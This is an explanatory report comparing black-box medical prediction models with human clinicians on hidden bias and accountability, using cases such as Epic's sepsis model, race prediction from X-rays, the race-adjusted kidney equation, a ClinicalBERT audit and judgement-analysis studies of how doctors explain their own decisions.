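# Black-Box Medical Models, Hidden Bias and Accountability, Compared with Human Clinicians

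## What a black-box model is and what it means to question a decision

Hospitals, clinics and insurers use statistical models to help decide which patients get a scan, a referral or a place on a treatment programme. Some of these models are black boxes, meaning that the doctors who use them and the patients they affect cannot follow how a patient's data led to a result. Critics worry that such a model could treat some groups of patients unfairly without anyone noticing or being held accountable. But doctors make unfair decisions too, and nobody can directly observe their reasoning either, so much of the debate is about whether a model or a doctor is easier to check.

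Suppose two women get breathless on the stairs. One asks her doctor why he hasn't referred her to a heart specialist. He says her heart tracing was normal and her blood count was low, so he wants to treat the anaemia before looking further. She can reply that her mother died of heart failure at fifty, and ask whether he would have said the same to a man. The other woman's clinic uses software to compute a score from each patient's record, and refers everyone who scores 8 or more. She scored 7. Her doctor can tell her the score and the cut-off, but doesn't know how the software calculated her score.

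Critics of black-box models object that doctors cannot find out why a model gave its advice. *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, notes that doctors with a difficult case can consult a colleague and ask for the reasons behind the advice. Most modern medical software cannot explain its advice, although some older software could. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s that recommended antibiotics, could trace back through its calculations and show the user how it had reached its recommendation. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) collects wider worries, including that opacity may conceal biases that endanger patients and may leave moral and legal responsibility unclear when a patient is harmed. In its strongest form, the objection is that a model applies one hidden rule to everyone it scores, and that if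 the rule disadvantages a group, neither an individual patient nor her doctor can tell. When the harm is discovered, the doctor can blame the software, the hospital can blame the vendor, and the vendor can cite trade secrets. In June 2026 the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), speaking about the tools that health insurers use to deny or delay care, said that AI "should never function as an unaccountable black box".

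Mullainathan (2019), who has tested both people and software for bias, gives the best statement of the opposing view in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. He recalls that testing hiring managers for racial bias meant months of faxing invented résumés to employers and waiting for calls. Testing a care-management algorithm, which selected patients for extra help and understated the needs of Black patients, was more like asking it "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times, which no doctor would agree to. Mullainathan also argues that people construct shifting explanations of their behaviour after the fact, whereas a programmer can update software once somebody has found the fault. Some defenders go further and hold that people are as opaque as models, so models should not have to be more transparent. But Mullainathan says the advantage of algorithms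 depends on regulation that did not exist when he wrote, including careful storage of the data behind each algorithm and a well-funded agency with trained auditors. Outsiders also need permission to test the model.

To some extent the two sides are talking about different things, because the critics want a reason for one woman's score of 7 and the defenders offer evidence about a hundred thousand scores.

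The models in this report are mostly of three kinds. A risk score turns entries in a patient's record into a number, such as the chance that the patient will return to hospital within thirty days of leaving. An image classifier sorts pictures, for example by separating retinal photographs that show diabetic eye disease from those that do not. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text; a doctor might give it case notes and ask for possible diagnoses. A committee can write a simple risk score by hand, but most other models are built by machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large collection of past examples. Nearly all modern image classifiers and language models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of these adjustable numbers.

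### Secret formulas and published networks

A model is a black box when the people who use it, or who live with its results, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This opacity has two sources. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary, and notes that some models are both.

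Secrecy alone is enough to make even a simple model a black box. Suppose the clinic's software gives 3 points for each emergency admission in the past year, 1 point for each long-term medicine, and 2 points to anyone over 75. (The formula is invented, but plenty of real scores are about this simple.) The second woman is 70, with one admission and four medicines, so she gets 3 + 4 = 7. As long as the vendor keeps the formula secret, it is a black box to her and her doctor. Publishing the formula would remove the opacity. She could then see that she was one point short and report an admission to another hospital that was missing from her record. Her doctor could ask why the formula leaves out family history.

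If the formula were instead a neural network and the developer published every number in it, anyone with a computer could rerun the calculation and get the same score. The model would no longer be secret, but the published numbers still would not show the woman what held her score down, because the network combines each entry in her record with the others through a great many sums, and no line of the arithmetic can be read as a reason.

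Rudin points out that outsiders at least know which variables a complicated but public model uses and can try to analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to run a simple model that is secret. Rudin's example from outside medicine is COMPAS, a proprietary program that the US justice system uses to predict who will be arrested again, and which may be fairly simple underneath. A company that depends on selling a secret formula also has a reason to make it longer, because outsiders can reconstruct a very short one from its results. Secrecy is a current problem in medicine, where most AI software comes from companies that do not want to disclose their code. A regulator, a court or a large customer can insist on disclosure, so secrecy at least has an obvious remedy. In a June 2025 policy, the AMA said that intellectual property deserves some protection, but that fear of infringement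 should not outweigh the need for explainable medical AI.

Hatherley and colleagues also list the user's own lack of technical training as a reason why a model may be opaque. A hospital's statistician may well be able to follow a model that the nurse who reads out its scores cannot. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Some models between a three-line formula and a large neural network are too complex for anyone to hold in mind whole, but their behaviour follows an understandable rule, for example that the estimated risk never falls as blood pressure rises.

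### Bias with and without race or sex in the data

Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by medical need, in how a doctor or a model treats or assesses groups of patients. Women get far more breast screening than men, but this is not bias because they also get far more breast cancer. A model may likewise use a patient's sex openly and for good medical reasons.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two legal doctrines of discrimination in the United States. Disparate treatment means acting with a discriminatory purpose, typically by treating people differently because of their race or sex. Disparate impact means an unjustified adverse effect on a group, regardless of intent. In the leading disparate impact case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high school diploma for promotion.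 The rule did not mention race but shut out most of the company's Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job.

The clinic's formula could fail in the same way. It doesn't include race, sex or income, but it gives points for admissions and medicines, which require a patient to reach a hospital and find someone willing to prescribe. A woman who lives two hours from the nearest emergency department, or whose previous doctors dismissed her complaints, ends up with fewer points than an equally ill patient who doesn't face these obstacles. If women in her position come mostly from one ethnic group, the formula puts that group at a disadvantage even without data on ethnicity.

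Deleting the race column is therefore a weak safeguard. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that AI systems can easily reconstruct such traits from other data, including records of how people use healthcare. Moreover, an auditor has to know who belongs to a group to find out whether a model disadvantages it, so somebody must still collect the information that the model is not supposed to use.

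How would one measure a difference that need does not justify? Jung and colleagues propose comparing people at the same level of what they call risk, meaning the expected benefit of acting. For referrals, let R be the probability, given everything known about a patient beforehand, that she has the heart condition the specialist would look for. The quantity of interest is then

Pr(referred | group A, R) − Pr(referred | group B, R),

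averaged over patients. If it is below zero, members of group A get fewer referrals than members of group B who need them just as much. The measure works for a doctor's decisions as well as for a model's, and it does not require anyone to prove a motive.

Comparing only patients who match on everything in the record can hide bias. The clinic's formula treats women with equal numbers of admissions and medicines alike, so the comparison misses the disadvantage that came in through those two variables. Statisticians call this included-variable bias. The proposed measure also has a weakness, because R is not recorded anywhere and analysts have to estimate it from incomplete records. They often learn the truth only about people on whom somebody acted; a heart condition that nobody investigates may never appear in the data. A finding of bias therefore always rests on a judgement about who needed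 care, which people can dispute.

### Giving reasons and passing tests

In everyday use, accountability is a looser word than bias, and its most useful definition comes from political science. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition also applies to a clinic.

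The first woman's doctor is clearly accountable in this sense. She can complain to the hospital or the licensing board, he has to give his reasons, and the board can ask an independent cardiologist whether they are sound and restrict his licence if they are not. Each of these parts matters. Bovens stresses that openness alone is not accountability, because information can be public without any particular body examining it. The possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information, although the consequences may come from somewhere other than the forum. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still get results by reporting to those who can.

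Software cannot be the accountable party, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. Accountability for a score therefore requires a named person or body that must explain the decision, can be judged on it, and can be made to correct it or pay damages.

One way such a body can defend its decision is to give reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe an explanation as an account, in terms a human can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The woman who asks her doctor whether he would have told a man the same thing is asking the second question. He can only say what he believes he would have done, whereas a technician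 can change "female" to "male" in the record given to a model and run it again.

The other route is for the model to pass tests. A hospital might show that patients the model did not flag rarely turned out to have heart disease, and that this held for women as well as men. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgement, from justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement is good. Good test results provide some justification for a model's decisions without explaining any of them. An explanation such as "the software marked you down because of your postcode" may also be accurate without justifying the decision.

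Questioning individual decisions and checking aggregate figures cannot replace each other. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in the aggregate, so questions about one patient at a time will miss them, however honest the answers. Aggregate figures cannot establish who was at fault in a particular case, and they are little comfort to the woman with the 7. A doctor can usually give reasons months later without having planned to, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that people's after-the-fact reasons are often inaccurate and affected by social pressure. Software can reproduce its calculation exactly if it was designed to save its inputs. Giving reasons also takes time, even for humans. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly do not, because their time is better spent on patients.

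The two routes can work together. In most US discrimination cases, the person complaining must first produce some evidence of intentional bias, but in a few areas, such as employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex are enough to make the decision-maker explain itself. The AMA has asked for both in medicine. In its 2025 policy, it asks for an independent third party, not the developer, to judge whether a clinical tool is explainable, and adds that explainability is no substitute for evidence such as randomised trials. For insurers' claim-review tools, it called in 2026 for disclosure of the clinical logic behind each refusal, regular audits, and a new audit whenever the model changes significantly.

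## How opacity keeps a biased model from being noticed

The audits the AMA wants can happen only if someone outside the company can examine the model or its results. Suppose a statistician suspects that the clinic's referral software scores women too low. Ideally she would have permission to run the model on invented patients, a statement of what the developer trained it to predict, the training data, and records of which real patients turned out to have heart disease. She can learn a lot from these without seeing the formula.

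### What an outside tester needs

Someone who can run the model can change only the patient's sex in a record and check whether the output changes. This test, called a counterfactual audit, would quickly catch a formula that subtracts a point for being a woman. It would miss the bias in a formula that adds points for prescriptions when doctors prescribe less to equally ill women, because both versions of the record list the same prescriptions.

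To find out whether a model underestimates one group's risk, an auditor needs to compare its scores with what later happened to patients in each group. This outcome audit might show that women who scored 7 had heart disease as often as men who scored 9. It requires only the scores and the diagnoses, but these are in confidential hospital records, so an outsider usually needs a hospital's help.

A developer can state a model's training target in one line, and that line may reveal a fault before anyone tests the model, such as using the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. With access to the training data, a statistician could see which patients are missing and whose illnesses nobody recorded, but not how the finished model behaves.

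A vendor can withhold nearly all of this. It can treat the formula and training data as trade secrets, and offer the model only through its own software so that nobody can run it on thousands of invented patients. Where the law allows, it can also use contracts to stop hospitals from publishing what they find. Epic Systems, whose record software serves about half of US patients, gives its customers full details of how it developed the current version of its sepsis detection model, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). This disclosure helps a hospital's own researchers but not a patient group or a journalist. The variables and weights in another Epic product, a score that sums up a patient's general health, are not public, according to *Integrating quantitative biometrics and automated risk stratification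 for ophthalmic surgical triage* (2026).

The hospitals best placed to test a model may have reasons not to test it thoroughly. A 2021 STAT News investigation found that Epic gave hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, argued that Epic's models needed more scrutiny than most because the company also controls the platform on which hospitals run other developers' models (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

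Regulators can demand information that vendors keep from everyone else, but little of it reaches the public. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Only 60 summaries included any assessment of bias, and only 17 gave results by race or ethnicity. The share with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found data on patients' race or ethnicity in 26 of the summaries for the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. These data may only describe who took part in the tests, not whether the device worked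 equally well for everyone.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found that no approved product in Japan had published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of the 20 products had results by make of scanner.

Someone may have checked for bias despite these gaps. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) points out that manufacturers submit more than the FDA publishes, partly because of confidentiality rules, so FDA reviewers may have considered results by group that never appeared in a summary. A hospital choosing between two products cannot tell whether they did.

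### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known example of a medical model that scored well for the wrong reason. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it to warn staff before a patient deteriorated. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*, the FDA did not clear an AI tool for detecting sepsis until 2024, and that tool came from a different company. For the first few years, hospitals therefore had little evidence about the model except Epic's own figures.

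Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Singh and colleagues published an independent test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported the researchers' complaint that hospitals were relying on confidential performance documents that had not been peer reviewed.

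In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traced the discrepancy to how Epic had built the model. The developers had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. The model could therefore do well in tests by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

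A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults measured how much this mattered. The model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time when the study counted scores from the whole hospital stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The figure fell to 62% when the study counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would be most useful.

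A shortcut like this can hide bias, although these figures are for all patients together and so do not show that the model was biased. Suppose two women develop sepsis at noon. A doctor orders a blood culture for the first at one o'clock, but does not take the second's symptoms seriously until six. If the score rises only after the order, the second woman's warning comes five hours later than the first's, and the doctor learns nothing new from either. A test that covers the whole stay counts both cases as successes, because both women eventually got a high score. If patients like the second woman mostly belong to one ethnic group, the model passes the test while repeating the doctors' bias.

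Hackstadt argues in *Beyond Explainability* (2026) that the model's circular logic could go unnoticed because the model was a black box. That is fair if "black box" means secret, but the model's complexity had little to do with it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of entries in the record, much like the clinic's points formula. A doctor who saw antibiotics in the list of inputs could have spotted the problem without testing the model.

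In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients. It is harder to follow than the original because it combines many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, but it performs better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When they used only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUCs were 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms remain common, and staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

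Researchers have also checked the second version for bias. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity, apart from those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. But the overall AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which is another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. The model may therefore still rely partly on the shortcut.

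The comparison by race has another problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Their audit therefore left patients with untreated sepsis out of the model's failures, and it would not show whether this happened more often in one group.

### Race in an X-ray

A doctor could at least have read the sepsis model's inputs. Image models can use information that doctors do not know is there.

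In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They used three large collections of chest X-rays and tested the networks on unused images from the same collection and on images from a different one. The AUCs for X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81). Radiologists generally assume that they cannot do this.

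The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using, and ruled out most of the obvious candidates:

| What the researchers used to predict race | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray image | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses attached to the chest X-rays | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age (for mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | about 0.65 |

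Removing information about bone density, or training on images from a single hospital or type of machine, made little difference to how well the networks predicted race. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one-ninth of the picture as with the whole. They could still predict race after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that no anatomy was visible. An earlier and much smaller study, of 1,296 chest X-rays, had reached an AUC of only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues think may be due to how its model was trained.

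Medical images have no race field to delete, and nobody knows what to blank out because the information about race is spread across the picture. Suppose doctors at the hospitals that supplied the training images had often missed a lung disease in Black patients, so that too many of those X-rays are labeled "healthy". The network fits those labels better if it gives lower disease scores to images with features associated with being Black, so training adjusts its numbers to do this even though nobody has entered anyone's race. The finished network then misses the disease in Black patients too, and neither a radiologist looking at the X-ray nor an engineer looking at the network's numbers would see why.

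Adding more Black patients to the training data would not solve this, because their labels would be wrong too. In MIT's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images*, study co-author Leo Anthony Celi said more generally that more representative data "is not a panacea".

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients, although the models were given only the X-rays. But a network that can learn to predict race will not necessarily use race when trained to find pneumonia, and the groups may differ in other ways that affect accuracy. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) examines whether disease-detection networks use race. It also mentions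 a case in which information that doctors overlook could help patients. Neural networks have predicted people's pain from knee X-rays, which could reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

### Odd word choices in a public model

In the lung disease example, the bias starts with the doctors who labelled the images. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, June 2026) argues that a model can also produce bias that its training data do not contain. Soetan tested ClinicalBERT, a language model that predicts missing words. Other researchers had made it by training a general-purpose model, BERT, further on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes and varied the description of the patient across eight combinations of race and sex, such as a White man or a Black woman, to see whether this changed the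 probability of words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed". Soetan then counted how often the same words appeared in the notes of real patients of each race.

Of the 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word counts. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients', yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Soetan calls this amplification, and concludes that most of the bias comes from the model and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

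That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Amplification normally means exaggerating a pattern in the data, whereas here the model reversed one. BERT learned from a large body of general text before it was trained on hospital notes, so the associations could come from that text, but Soetan counted words only in the notes. Some of the reversals also involve tiny differences in the notes. Two concern "agreed", which appeared 5.38 times per 10,000 tokens (roughly, words) in Black patients' notes and 5.17 times in White patients'. The paper's counts also conflict for "compliance", which is more common in Black patients' notes in one table but more common in White patients' notes in the appendix. The tables list only 17 of the 32 differences. Soetan acknowledges that the counts ignore context and that phrases such as "Black male" may be rare in the original notes. It is also unclear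 whether small changes in word probabilities would affect anyone's treatment.

Even so, the audit is a good reason to test the finished model as well as read its training data. ClinicalBERT is a neural network that nobody can follow step by step, but anyone can download it. Soetan could therefore run the test without a vendor's permission, as can anyone who wants to check the results.

### One flaw at hundreds of hospitals

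A biased doctor affects only his own patients, and a woman who feels that he has dismissed her can see someone else. But if her score comes from a biased model, she will get the same score at another clinic that uses the same software. Popular models also affect many patients. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

A model's bias can affect thousands of patients without any one doctor noticing. Suppose a model misses a disease in 10% of the men who have it and 15% of the women. If a doctor sees 20 women with the disease in a year, the model would miss about three of them, compared with two if it worked as well for women as for men. The doctor could not tell that difference from chance, but among 10,000 women with the disease, it would mean 500 extra missed cases. Each patient has even less evidence than her doctor. The model's output also doesn't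 look like prejudice, because a computer applies the same rule to everyone, without any hostility toward women.

Scale also makes the flaw easier to find once somebody pools the records, because nobody would put 500 extra missed cases down to chance. But that person needs data from many patients and a reason to split them by sex. A reassuring result at one hospital may not hold at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a test at nine hospitals, the first version of the sepsis model did worse at those with more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. The second version's accuracy varied between health systems, even though each had trained it on its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alarm at a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another.

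### The published kidney formula

Defenders of black-box models can reply that transparent formulas have hidden bias too. For about two decades, US laboratories estimated kidney function with published equations that gave Black patients a different result from everyone else.

The equations for estimating kidney function start from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing, and adjust for age and sex. The two standard versions, from 1999 and 2009, also adjusted for race. In the 2009 version, CKD-EPI, the laboratory multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The developers added this factor because Black participants in their studies had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but the evidence for this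 was weak.

A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier, which can delay treatment. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. If the equation gives a White man 18, it gives a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine level 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is too high for him to start building up waiting time.

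Medical journals had published the kidney function equations, including their adjustment for race, and many laboratory reports listed two results, one of them for African American patients. A few researchers objected, but most hospitals kept the adjustment until medical students and doctors began campaigning against it in the late 2010s. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race, and in 2022 the US transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates to decide when a patient's waiting time begins.

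So publishing a formula does not guarantee that anyone will object to it. Publication did make the race adjustment easier to argue against once the debate began, because critics could work out its effect on any patient with a calculator and challenge the claim about muscle directly. Outsiders could not check Epic's first sepsis model this way, even though it was also a fairly simple formula. Yet an independent test exposed the sepsis model's poor accuracy three years after its release, while the published race adjustment lasted about twenty years.

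One reason is that the Michigan researchers had a clear standard to test against, the record of which patients had developed sepsis. Outcome data could not settle the kidney dispute in the same way. The race adjustment had made estimates more accurate on average for Black participants in the original studies, and the 2021 equation tends to underestimate Black patients' kidney function slightly. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's muscle or kidneys, so a formula could be accurate on average and still keep a Black man off the waiting list when a White man with the same kidney function would qualify.

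## What questioning a clinician reveals and what it misses

The students and doctors who campaigned against the kidney adjustment asked what it was for and disputed the answer. A patient can do the same with her own doctor's decision, and may get a result in minutes. The woman whose doctor wants to treat her anaemia before he looks at her heart can tell him that her mother died of heart failure at fifty. If he didn't know that, he can refer her before she leaves the room. She can also challenge his reasoning by pointing out that a tracing taken while she is lying still may look normal even if her heart struggles when she climbs stairs. The woman who scored 7 could tell her doctor the same things, but he doesn't know whether the software has already counted them, so he can't tell whether they are a reason to overrule the score.

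Questioning can also reveal reasons that nobody could infer from a list of prescriptions. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, asked 34 family doctors around Plymouth, England, what made them more or less likely to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. Although smoking raises the risk of heart disease, 19 said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, while 11 said they were more likely to. Some of those who held back thought the drug would be wasted on a patient whose smoking was the bigger danger. Others withheld it to pressure the patient to quit, and a common view amounted to "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" Patients, colleagues and licensing boards can dispute any of these reasons once they hear it.

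But doctors can give their real reasons only if they know them. For decades, psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly with a method called judgement analysis.

### Inferring a doctor's reasons from his decisions

Judgement analysis estimates, without asking a doctor, how much each piece of information affects his decisions. A researcher writes descriptions of imaginary patients, all covering the same items, or cues, such as age and blood pressure. The doctor rates each patient, for example by how likely he would be to refer her. The researcher then uses regression to weight the cues so that their sum comes as close as possible to the doctor's ratings. Finally, the doctor says how much each cue influenced him, and the researcher compares his account with the weights.

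In an invented example, a doctor sees one patient for each combination of three cues (heart tracing, family history and sex) and rates how likely he would be to refer each patient, from 0 to 100.

| Heart tracing | Family history of heart disease | Rating if a woman | Rating if a man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | No | 20 | 36 |
| Normal | Yes | 26 | 38 |
| Abnormal | No | 62 | 74 |
| Abnormal | Yes | 64 | 84 |

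Because every combination appears exactly once, the weights are just differences between averages. Patients with an abnormal tracing average 71 and the rest average 30, so the tracing is worth 41 points. Family history is worth 5 points (53 against 48), and being a man is worth 15 (58 against 43). The regression equation is

rating = 20 + 41 × abnormal tracing + 5 × family history + 15 × male,

where each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. Now the doctor scores the influence of each cue out of 10, and gives the tracing 9, family history 7 and sex 0. He is right about the tracing, but he has greatly overrated family history and missed the effect of sex altogether. The equation cannot settle whether he is biased. He might reply that heart disease is more common in men of this age, and then the argument would be about whether that justifies 15 points.

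Real studies use more cues, so they cannot show doctors every combination. Evans and colleagues gave each doctor 130 imaginary patients described by 13 cues. A computer generated the patients at random so that the cues were almost unrelated to one another. In real patients, age and blood pressure tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which one a doctor is responding to.

The method could mislead if doctors judge real patients differently from descriptions on a screen. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, describe a check in which rheumatologists judged real patients in clinic and then, some weeks later, judged the same findings on paper. In a typical result, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The equation also only predicts what a doctor will decide, and *Do physician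 outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* points out that it need not describe how he thinks. Still, if the weights he states predict his decisions badly, his patients have reason to doubt his account.

### What doctors say and what they do

The Plymouth doctors were right about the most important cue, the cholesterol level, but wrong about several others. For each cue, the table shows how many doctors said it made them more likely to prescribe and how many showed a statistically significant effect in that direction.

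| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings showed this (of 33) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Signs of narrowed arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Being male | 25 | 5 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, because a cue could have had a real effect that was too small to detect with 130 patients. But the average weight for family history was only 0.06 on a scale where 1 would mean that nothing else counted, and most doctors had rated its influence at about 7 out of 10. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know these risk factors matter but cannot weigh so many at once.

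Doctors who said they had ignored a cue usually had, but those who said they had used one might not have. A patient should therefore be less confident in her doctor's answer if he says he took her family history into account than if he says he ignored it.

Rheumatologists were no better at describing how they judged patients. Kirwan and colleagues report that the doctors' own descriptions accounted for only 34% of the variation in their ratings of new patients, while equations computed from the doctors' past ratings accounted for 88%. In the more recent *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, such equations accounted for 78% of the variation in Irish family doctors' ratings of the severity of patients' back pain.

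Doctors who misdescribe their own reasoning can also think they agree when they don't. In one study that Kirwan and colleagues review, two doctors described how they diagnosed ear infections. If both had followed the methods they described, they would have agreed on 80% of cases, but the equations fitted to their actual diagnoses agreed on only 58%.

Another experiment in the same review comes close to a direct test of questioning. Two specialists judged which of 90 imaginary patients were suitable for an international study of rheumatoid arthritis, and the correlation between their judgements was 0.63. They spent an hour discussing their decisions in detail, then judged 30 more patients, and the correlation was 0.64. Next they saw charts of the weights each had been using, discussed those for another hour, and judged 60 more patients, and the correlation rose to 0.76. The experiment had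 only two doctors and no comparison group, so the extra hour of talk could explain some of the improvement. But the first hour had barely changed their agreement, even though both were experts who wanted to agree and could ask each other for reasons.

Doctors may know how they decide but be bad at putting it into numbers. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, tested this by asking 32 British family doctors to recognise their own policies. About ten months after a prescribing task, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts showing the weight given to each cue, one based on the doctor's own decisions and the others on colleagues'. The doctor picked the three charts most likely to be his or her own, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The doctors then repeated this with charts of the ratings they and their colleagues had given when asked what influenced them.

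| Prescribing decision | Found the chart of their actual decisions | Found the chart of their own stated ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cholesterol-lowering drugs | 17 of 30 (57%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Drugs to prevent migraine | 12 of 30 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The doctors therefore knew something about their own policies, though not much. For cholesterol drugs, only seven of the 30 ranked the chart of their actual decisions first, compared with two or three expected from guessing. More surprisingly, they were no better at identifying the chart of what they themselves had said. They had given those ratings ten months earlier, and many of the charts looked alike, so the test may partly have measured memory. Harries adds that a doctor who had given textbook answers could also succeed without any self-knowledge, by choosing the chart that looked most like textbook practice.

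A second experiment examined where doctors' beliefs about their own reasoning come from. Thirty of the doctors judged 100 patients whose details were hidden until the doctor chose to reveal them, so the computer could record what each doctor looked at. Harries and colleagues reported both experiments in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). They concluded that doctors' ratings of what influenced them resembled the information they had looked at, but not the information they had used.

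The figures in the thesis are less clear-cut. Among the 19 doctors whose policies had stayed stable, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with how often the doctor looked at each cue and 0.46 with how much it affected the decision. But the doctors had given those ratings after the earlier task, and the correlation with their decisions on that task was 0.55, which narrows the gap. How often a doctor looked at a cue predicted its effect about as well (0.59), so an observer could have learned as much about a doctor's decisions by counting what he looked at as by asking him. An honest doctor may give a wrong answer because he remembers reading the family history and assumes that it made a difference.

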